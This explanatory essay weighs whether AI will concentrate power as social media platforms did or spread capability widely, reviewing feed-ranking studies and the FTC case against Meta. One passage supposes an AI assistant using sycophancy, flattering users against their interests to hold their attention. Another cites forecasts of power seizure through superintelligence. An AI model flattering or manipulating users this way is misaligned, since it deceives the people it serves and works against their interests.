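# Will AI concentrate power as social media platforms did, or spread capability widely?

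## The two scenarios and the argument behind each

Social media services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X are platforms, meaning that their owners set the terms on which other people publish, meet or trade there. Users see a feed, which is a stream of posts ranked by software that predicts how they will respond to each one. The software gives most weight to responses the company can measure, such as clicks, replies, shares, time spent and return visits, which are together called engagement. Engagement optimisation means ranking content, or training a system, to increase engagement. The early promise of these services was that they would give a voice to people who had never owned a newspaper or a television station. Billions of people now have accounts, but a few companies use formulas to decide whose posts other users see.

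More than a billion people use conversational AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, every week, according to UN News (2026). Some people expect this to lead to a capture scenario, in which a few firms control advanced AI and profit from their users' attention and dependence. (This is different from regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator.) Others expect a broad-access scenario, in which most people can use capable AI cheaply and for their own ends.

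### Models, weights and compute

An AI product is separate from the model behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A model of this kind is a very large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next, and training adjusts them over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

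A company needs compute, meaning chips and data centres, both to train a model and to run it for customers. The United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). These national shares don't show how many companies within each country hold the machines.

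A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Most American frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can change the price, alter the model or close a customer's account. A developer that publishes the weights, making the model "open weights", gives up most of that control because other people can then reuse, modify or adapt the model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. A developer can also narrow the gap to a closed model without having its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

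### What concentration of power means

Writers on the two scenarios use "power" in two senses, which explains some of their disagreement. In *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all*, Simo (2025) uses it to mean the ability to make better decisions, shape one's surroundings and control one's own destiny. A patient who becomes able to understand her blood test gains this kind of power without anyone else losing it. Critics of social media usually mean a relation between people, in which some decide for others. From here on, "concentration of power" means a state in which few people or organisations can decide outcomes for many, who have little means to refuse or correct them. Someone may gain a great deal of the first kind of power while losing some of the second, because being allowed to use a model does not give them a copy of it or a say in decisions about it.

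In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The experts gave power centralisation a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, ranking it fourth. They put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts work on AI risk, and such people tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. Each rated only the risks they knew. The category also combined concentrated power with the unfair distribution of benefits, so the figures don't measure either one separately.

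Some of the literature covers a far more drastic concentration of power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. The capture scenario could come about without any such seizure of power, through ordinary commerce, with governments still in place and every user having agreed to the terms of service.

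### The people who posed the choice

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a March 2024 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued that AI shares five attributes through which social media had harmed society. Sanders is a data scientist and Schneier is a security technologist, and both are affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

The first is advertising. The early web had no easy way to take very small payments and its users expected free access, so advertising became the obvious business model, and it led platforms to put engagement first. Sanders and Schneier expected the same pressure to bring advertisements into conversations with chatbots, where a user would struggle to tell a good answer from a paid mention. The second, surveillance, follows from advertising, because a platform that sells targeted advertisements has to know its users,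 and a personal assistant would need to know more about them than any search engine or email provider does. Their third attribute is virality, which lets a post reach millions of people within minutes and rewards outrage and falsehood. The fourth is lock-in, which makes a service hard to leave. People who leave Facebook leave behind the friends who stay, and people who leave an assistant would lose the knowledge it has accumulated about their lives. The fifth is monopolisation. Network effects make a service more valuable to each user as others join, which pushes a few firms into dominance, and lock-in keeps them there.

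Sanders and Schneier did not think the outcome was settled. They called the five attributes double-edged and recommended antitrust enforcement, limits on advertising, AI tools built by governments, and rules that let users carry their data to a competitor. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (December 2025), they wrote that a technology meant to give individuals influence "ended up controlling us". They also granted that AI in theory amplifies the power of whoever uses it, and pointed readers to non-commercial alternatives such as Apertus, a public model from Switzerland.

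By then the heads of AI companies were using similar language. In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, which describes social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour departs from what people want. He argues that feeds track a user's short-term preferences very well and exploit them at the expense of long-term ones. Economists draw a related distinction between the preferences people reveal through behaviour, which feeds learn from, and the preferences they state when asked. Altman proposed that developers first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

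Fidji Simo wrote her memo that July, a few weeks before she joined OpenAI as chief executive of applications. She argued that every major shift in technology can widen access to power or further concentrate wealth and power, usually among people who already have money, credentials and connections. In her view, the outcome depends on deliberate choices about how companies build and share the technology.

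In *Our principles*, OpenAI's statement of 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that either a small handful of companies could hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people could hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. He also wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI laboratories alone. But he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the new risks.

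Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, made the fullest case for broad access in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. It extends his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which contrasted AI for every individual with AI that a central authority directs towards automating work. In the essay, he promises free versions for billions of people, defends open-weight models and treats a balance of power among many users as the foundation of safety.

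Several people who argue for broad access therefore run the companies that the capture case is about. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", though advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important but objected that only Meta would gain if everybody used Meta's (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Altman told a podcaster that same month that he feared a handful of companies or people could control AI. OpenAI's most powerful models remained closed, although it had released two smaller open-weight ones in 2025 (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

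Profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, and the critics have interests too. Schneier works for Inrupt, whose software helps people hold and move their own data, one of the remedies he recommends. But because chief executives can profit from what they say, their stated intentions are weak evidence of what their companies will do. Prices, product decisions and published weights are better evidence.

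### The argument for capture

None of these authors numbers their premises. Put in order, the case for expecting capture has four:

1. Firms that earn their money from attention optimise their products to hold it.
2. Attention, once a firm holds it, becomes lasting power over users.
3. AI firms face the same incentive.
4. The economics of AI leave few suppliers, and users cannot easily leave them.

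The first premise is that a company's source of income shapes its product. If revenue rises with the time users spend, teams that test new designs will tend to keep the ones that increase that time, even if nobody in the company wishes users harm.

The second premise is short but important. A user who spends two hours on a service can still close it, so time spent does not by itself give the company power. The company gains power only if that time leaves it with personal data, users' habits, an audience that shops and politicians can reach no other way, or money to fight legislation. Sanders and Schneier borrow an account of this process from the writer Cory Doctorow, in which a platform first serves its users well, then exploits them for the benefit of business customers, and finally takes back the value for itself.

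In 2024 the third premise was a prediction. It doesn't require a feed, since an assistant might keep people using it through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A company that earns its money from subscriptions or business customers would have less incentive to capture attention, though subscriptions also earn the most when customers are afraid to cancel.

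The fourth premise claims that suppliers are few and that switching between them is hard. The argument needs both claims, because a company that treats its users badly will lose them if switching is easy, even where suppliers are few. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, judged in June 2026 that the leading companies were within a few months of one another and that ChatGPT and Claude were "fairly interchangeable". That supports the claim that suppliers are few but counts against the claim that switching is hard, at least for the present. Assistants also lack the strongest tie that social media has on its users, because an assistant's answers do not get worse when one's friends use a different one. For switching to be hard, accumulated personal context would have to keep users with an assistant as friends kept them on Facebook.

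Virality is not one of the four premises. An AI's private answer to one person does not spread by itself, and when Sanders and Schneier apply virality to AI, they describe machine-made posts and fake accounts flooding existing social networks. They add that the tools for this will be available to everyone, rich or not, so their warning about virality assumes broad access.

### The argument for broad access

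The opposing case has three premises, numbered here to continue the list:

5. AI capability becomes cheap and copyable fast.
6. Using it gives people real power.
7. Wide access is safe enough to permit.

In support of the fifth, Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity that runs it as machines take over the building of data centres. Zuckerberg instead observes that competitors copy innovations within months. Of the two mechanisms, only copying does much to reduce concentration, because it adds owners of AI, while falling costs make AI cheaper to rent from existing owners.

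Simo supports the sixth premise with everyday cases: a tutor for every subject, an explanation of a lab report, a business that one person can start without programmers. She also cites a 2024 report by Shopify, which sells online shop software, that solo entrepreneurs with AI tools launched 70% faster than those without. Entrepreneurs who adopt new tools early may have been faster anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the tools.

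Zuckerberg's argument is about relative power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, and that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now, when the richer side can often afford better counsel. This conclusion depends on the lawyers being roughly equal, but he plans to offer a free version and auction extra compute to those who want more. If more compute buys a better lawyer, the richer litigant keeps an advantage. That advantage might well be smaller than today's, but the thought experiment doesn't show that it would be.

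Unlike the others, the seventh premise is about what developers and governments ought to allow. Zuckerberg would restrict individuals only when "truly required", because he expects defenders to have more compute than attackers. Altman puts alignment before distribution. According to Wheatley, Altman also worries that people afraid of losing control of AI could trade liberty for safety and end up ruled by a few. That risk is real, but someone can doubt the seventh premise without having to favor leaving the strongest models with a few trusted firms. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, answered Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to pause advanced AI development, which would keep such models from the firms as well.

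### Where the two arguments meet

Altman's principles present the outcomes as alternatives, but most of the seven premises can be true together. The fourth is largely about the most advanced models at any given time, while the fifth is about a given level of capability, which may be very expensive one year and cost very little the next. Last year's best model could therefore run on a laptop while three companies own this year's. Zuckerberg says both that rivals copy innovations in months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. How much the lead matters depends on the task. Last year's model may be good enough to help with a tax form but not to defend a bank against attackers who have this year's.

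The incentive to hold attention (premise 3) can also coexist with real benefits to users (premise 6). A free assistant can teach someone to program while also learning which tone brings them back each evening. Meta's plan centres on free access for billions of people, but somebody has to pay for the compute, and advertisers are the obvious candidates.

The two arguments conflict directly over whether cheap copying prevents lock-in. If a good model is cheap, anyone is allowed to run it, and users can take their history with them, then leaving a supplier is easy and the fourth premise fails. The premise may still hold, however far prices fall, if the copies are much worse or users can't take their history.

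Zuckerberg himself also warns that once AI systems can improve themselves, a single one running on a fraction of the world's compute could gain more effective intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other frontier developers and sympathetic cloud companies build enough compute to keep pace in self-improvement while still devoting a large majority of it to people's own goals. Broad access would then depend on how a few companies choose to divide the compute they own.

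## What engagement optimisation does to a feed

According to premise 1, firms that make money from attention optimise their products to hold it. The feed is a good place to test this because companies have published parts of their ranking systems, and researchers have compared engagement-ranked feeds with feeds ordered in other ways. Much of the evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter, which outsiders have found easier to study than Facebook or TikTok.

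### How software ranks a post

Ranking starts with a set of candidates, the posts that a service could show one user at one moment. In the documentation for code it released in 2026, X describes two sources of candidates: accounts the user follows, and a search through posts from everyone else. A neural network then estimates how likely this user is to respond to each candidate in each of several ways. The responses that PPC Land lists in *X's algorithm source code drops* include liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, following the author and dwelling on the post, but also muting the author or marking the post as uninteresting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates from the highest total to the lowest:

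score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on for every response

Responses that suggest dislike have negative weights, so a post that many people would block ranks lower. The probabilities come from past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights and so decides which behaviour counts as a sign of a good post.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15, and the network makes these predictions for one user:

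| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful advice on appealing a parking fine | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| An enraging insult to people in the user's city | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79 |

The insult scores more than three times as high, although the user would say she prefers the advice. It ranks higher because she is more likely to reply to it, not because the formula measures anger, and it would do so with any reply weight above 1.5. A negative weight could reverse the order. If there were also a 6% chance of her marking the insult as uninteresting, and that response had a weight of −10, the insult's score would fall to 0.19.

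The weights Twitter published in 2023 heavily favoured replies. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, reported an analyst's reading that a like was worth half a repost and a reply was worth 27 reposts, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, half that ratio. On either reading, a small chance of a reply could outweigh a large chance of a like.

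The 2023 formula had better features too. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback, which let users teach the system what to leave out. It also approved that Twitter did not seem to predict whether someone would pause over a post while scrolling, since people will stare at things they would never choose to share. X's 2026 code does predict dwell time.

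Facebook made a similar choice about weights in January 2018, when Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interaction" instead of relevant content. The company gave less weight to clicks and more to shares, reactions and comments. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) cites internal documents in which Facebook staff describe predicting whether a user would reshare a post and how much activity this would prompt among the user's friends. Reports based on such documents suggest the company made the change to raise engagement. This evidence supports premise 1 more directly than the published formulas do, because a formula shows what a company optimises but not why.

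### What users do and what they say they want

The user in the example replies to the insult (her revealed preference) but says she prefers the advice (her stated preference). If people's revealed and stated preferences usually agreed, engagement would be a convenient measure of what they want, and optimising for it would do little harm.

A user's feed may be angry because they chose to follow angry people, or because they like those people's angriest posts best. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed a study to separate these explanations, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the ten tweets at the top of the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user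 followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and they were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Reading the engagement-ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). It also made them feel happier, but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants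 people to come back.

Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (0.18 SD). The overall advantage must therefore have come from non-political tweets. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to which jokes or sports posts people want, but a poor guide to which political posts they want.

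Milli and colleagues then built each person an alternative feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed, but almost entirely because the selection removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People who choose their own political reading may therefore build an echo chamber, where they mostly meet opinions they already hold. The researchers found a partial remedy. When a person had rated several tweets equally, putting the less hostile ones first reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

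These results describe what people saw at one moment. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the alternative feed could draw on only twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The chronological feed also partly reflected Twitter's ranking, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

A rating of a single tweet can also depend on mood, while a person's values are steadier. In a Stanford-led study, Epstein and colleagues therefore compared the feed with what users said they cared about. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, on 19 basic values such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers ordered the values by how much each one raised the chance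 that a post from a followed account would reach the ranked "For You" feed, and compared that order with each user's own. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between people's values and the values that the ranking promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive. These correlations are weak, so the ranking did not consistently promote the opposite of what people value, but a system that had learned what its users care about should produce a clearly positive correlation.

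Replies may explain the gap. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values about as well as the accounts they followed did. The posts they replied to matched much less well, with a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of the responses, but X has given them a large weight. If people reply to argue, the network learns to show them more posts they will argue with. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarises this as people engaging more with content they disagree with, which is too broad because likes and reposts show the opposite. The sample of individual responses is also small, at 961 from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

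Participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose which values their feeds should promote. The resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds.

### How responses shape the next ranking

Ranking affects what people see and respond to, and their responses affect the next ranking. Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop. News items lie along a line with the truth in the middle, and each user has an opinion on the same line. Most items and most users are near the middle. Users arrive one at a time and see the items in order of popularity. They are more likely to click on items near the top, and most also favour items from their own side. After clicking, some users "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η, the extra weight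 that the platform gives to highlights.

The model assumes that users highlight only items close to their own opinion, and that users with extreme opinions highlight more often. The second assumption has support from data on more than ten million American Facebook users, among whom people at the political extremes did a disproportionate share of the sharing of political news. There was no such pattern for sport or entertainment. In the long run, the clicks going to items at a point y on the line are roughly proportional to

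(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) measures how common such items are and μ(y) measures how readily people who click on them also highlight them. If η is zero, clicks follow the supply of items, which is greatest near the truth. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.05 for a moderate item and 0.30 for an extreme one. If η is 10, the bracket comes to 1.5 for the moderate item and 4 for the extreme one. The extreme item rises in everyone's feed, including the feeds of people who would never have liked it.

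In simulations, raising the weight η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. The distance between what the two sides clicked on grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also increased, so a company would have reason to choose the higher weight even if nobody there wanted to mislead or divide anyone. The result depends on who highlights. When every user is equally likely to highlight, which is more realistic for film recommendations than for politics, the same increase lowers the two distances to 1.7 and 1.3. Most highlights then come from the large group near the truth, so popularity becomes a useful way of pooling what they know.

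The model uses one popularity score for everybody, unlike X's system, which makes predictions for each user. Germano and colleagues also tried a version with separate rankings for left and right. This personalisation further increased engagement and polarisation but had little effect on accuracy.

They then looked for the same effect in surveys from Italy and the United States taken around Facebook's 2018 change. People who relied on the internet, and on Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely to report extreme positions than people who did not. They also became more hostile to the other side. This fits the model, but the two groups may have diverged for other reasons. Researchers working with Meta around the 2020 American election put some Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds and found no effect on their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues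 answer that three months may be too short, and that changing the feed of a few users does not change what everybody else posts. Both points are reasonable, but they make the model harder to refute with experiments that outsiders can run.

### The case for ranking by engagement

Users come back to these feeds every day, and nobody forces them to. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed increased engagement, but it also moved political opinion to the right. Economists have usually trusted evidence of what people do over surveys, because a survey answer commits them to nothing and may not predict their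 behaviour. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants more foreign reporting may be describing the person she would like to be. Honest answers can also be partisan, as the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences suggests.

Chronological order also has faults. It favours whoever posts most often, buries an important post from this morning under trivial ones from the last hour, and shows nothing from people the user has not yet found. Users in the 2023 Twitter study liked it slightly less overall. Its simplicity makes it a useful baseline for experiments, but not necessarily a good design for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

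Still, people can return to a service without endorsing how it ranks posts. A user who wants to hear from her friends has to take the feed that comes with them. People can also choose something, enjoy it and still regret the choice. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the content they actually wanted, and they enjoyed it more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

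That last result should interest companies as well as their critics, because it suggests that a company can lose users later by increasing engagement now. Some companies have acted on the idea. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many platforms ask users about individual posts, predict how other users would answer, and include the predictions in the ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. But engagement still dominates the ranking scores because platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks.

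Asking people about single posts may also be the wrong way to find out what they want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed would put first. They thought about the balance of the whole feed and weighed values such as trustworthiness and relevance against each other. A "show less" button cannot record preferences about that balance or those trade-offs. The same difficulty arises when developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of single answers.

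### Whether a less hostile feed can keep its users

In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested whether a feed has to be hostile for people to enjoy it. If it does, companies could say that they are only giving users what they want. On Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds, the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Facebook do, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme and most prolific users.

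Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. For political posts alone after the election, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school publication Kellogg Insight, reports an increase of 57.3%. People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to overestimate their network's hostility to the other party. They were worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, although the two accounts disagree about whether they overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance.

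The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxic content than the engagement-ranked one, and after the election the people who used it said they enjoyed Bluesky more. So a feed can be less toxic without being less enjoyable, at least for these users over two months. Bluesky's users lean left, and people who had already chosen a smaller network may have liked conflict less than those who stayed on X.

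According to Kellogg Insight, the researchers only gave less prominence to accounts that engagement ranking promotes too much, and made no decisions about content. Northwestern University describes a feed that also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If the second description is right, part of the fall in toxicity came directly from demoting toxic posts, and a company using the method would have to decide what counts as toxic.

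The engagement-ranked feed did not lead people to post, like or share significantly more than the other feeds did. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic posts. The Germano model would lead us to expect this, since a small and very active group supplies most of the likes and replies, and the software treats those reactions as a sign of what everybody wants.

In a larger experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months from September 2024. They tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' own. Some promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, one also demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the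 other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations).

Most of the decline in reported experience came from two designs, one that added news and one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, which is closer to the Bluesky design, reduced polarisation without significantly worsening reported experience. People seem to mind the added material more than the reduction in hostility. The extension worked only on desktop computers, however, and 62% of participants leaned Democratic, so the results are weak evidence of how most people would respond to such a feed on their phones.

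Advertisers pay for something closer to time spent than to enjoyment. Across the five rankings, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's own ranking had already kept people on the site for as long as possible, replacing it should have reduced their time there. X may be aiming at something else, such as use on phones or retention over years, or it may be failing to achieve its aim. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform has found the best available trade-off between its own interests and society's.

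A shorter experiment on X found an equally small commercial effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues moved posts attacking political opponents up or down in people's feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling and visited X about as often as the control group, 1.49 times a day against 1.53. They spent a little less time there and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

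These experiments weaken a common argument against social media, that companies have to enrage people to make money. They weaken premise 1 less, because it is about holding attention by whatever means work. Outrage may be mostly a by-product of giving replies and shares too much weight, and a company that reduced that weight could end up with calmer users who stayed longer.

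## How attention turned into corporate power

Premise 2, that holding users' attention gives a firm lasting power over them, isn't obviously true. MySpace was the most popular social network in the United States, but Facebook overtook it in about 2009.

The usual explanation of why Facebook lasted longer is that attention brings in advertising revenue and data about behaviour, which the company uses to improve how it ranks content. Users stay because their friends are there and they would lose something by leaving. On this account, deciding what so many people see then gives the company influence over publishers, advertisers and public opinion.

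Some of the best evidence on these steps comes from a lawsuit that Meta won. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, accused Meta of preserving a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) draws on more than six weeks of testimony and on internal experiments that outside researchers could not have run.

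### Money, data and better ranking

Meta turns attention into money by selling advertisements. A witness told the court that Meta shows a certain number of advertisements per hour, so it shows fewer when people spend less time on its platforms. Its advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024.

Attention also produces data. Meta records how often each user clicks on advertisements and how much, if at all, they reduce her use of the app. It then adjusts the share of advertisements in her feed, so people who tolerate more of them see more. Boasberg compared this to a cinema's student discount, which doesn't prove that the cinema has a monopoly. He is right about that, but Meta estimates each user's tolerance from years of data on her behaviour, which a cinema does not do.

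Most users seem to accept the bargain. When Facebook stopped showing advertisements to a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time on it. European regulators require Meta to offer versions without advertisements, which cost €5.99 or €7.99 a month, and fewer than one user in 10,000 has taken the offer.

Meta's response to TikTok shows how money buys better ranking. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed of videos chosen by predicted interest, regardless of who posted them. Meta copied the format as Reels, adding it to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, including training and running a large AI model. To measure the effect, it withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it.

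TikTok's rise is evidence against the stronger claim that an established company's data protect it from all competition. TikTok began without such data on American users, yet by early 2025 more than 170 million of them used it every month. But its owner, ByteDance, was already one of China's largest internet companies, so Meta's data may still help to keep out competitors with less money.

### Why people stay

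Economists often value a free service by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give it up. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues describe a problem with this method in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). A student who quits Instagram on her own misses what everyone else is talking about, so the payment she asks for includes compensation for being left out, a harm the service itself creates.

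They ran experiments with American college students, using real payments, to separate the two. Users asked for an average of $59 to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks while others stayed, and $47 for Instagram. When the deactivation would include their fellow students, users were instead willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the service did not exist.

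Students may feel left out more keenly than older people do, and giving up an app for four weeks is different from living in a world where it doesn't exist. But the experiments show that daily use is poor evidence of consent. It can make sense for each person to stay while others do, even though many would prefer that nobody stayed.

The trap was deeper for TikTok than for Instagram, even though posts from friends matter less on TikTok. Users may therefore fear missing a shared culture more than losing touch with particular people. If so, the trap keeps them on whichever platform is popular, but it gives no single company a permanent hold on them, because users can move together to another one.

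The trial evidence supports this. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Short videos by strangers had replaced most of their friends' posts. An internal email described many people's friend lists as stale, full of people they no longer wanted to hear from. On a given day, only about one in 20 active Facebook users shares an original post in the main feed. Friends are therefore less of a reason to stay on Facebook now than they were in 2012.

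Some of that contact has moved to private messages. In 2018, Facebook users already sent 63 messages for every post. A messaging service is useless without the people its users want to reach, and Meta owns two of the largest, Messenger and WhatsApp. Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that WhatsApp did not belong in the market under dispute, so we can learn little from the ruling about lock-in in messaging, where it may now be strongest.

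John List, an economist hired by Meta, tested how hard it is to get people to use its apps less. He tracked 6,000 people and paid one group $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. That group reduced its use by about two-thirds. People can evidently give up hours of scrolling for a modest sum, although using an app less is easier than leaving it.

List also measured where the time went. People who cut back on Facebook turned to Instagram at four times the rate their earlier habits would predict, compared with 2.7 times for TikTok and 2.1 times for YouTube. Cutting back on Facebook therefore often meant spending more time on another Meta product.

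### What control of the feed does to publishers and opinion

A company that ranks posts also decides how much of an audience each publisher gets. In the X experiment described earlier, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one, where political activists and entertainers had a larger share. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so news may lose its share because fewer people respond to it. The effect on a newspaper that depends on X for readers is the same whether or not anyone at X intended it.

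The best evidence of power over publishers and advertisers comes from Google rather than a social network. Two federal judges have ruled that Google illegally monopolised markets in online search and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. Google had paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. Google benefited most from an audience when it also controlled how people reached its product. Both sides have appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

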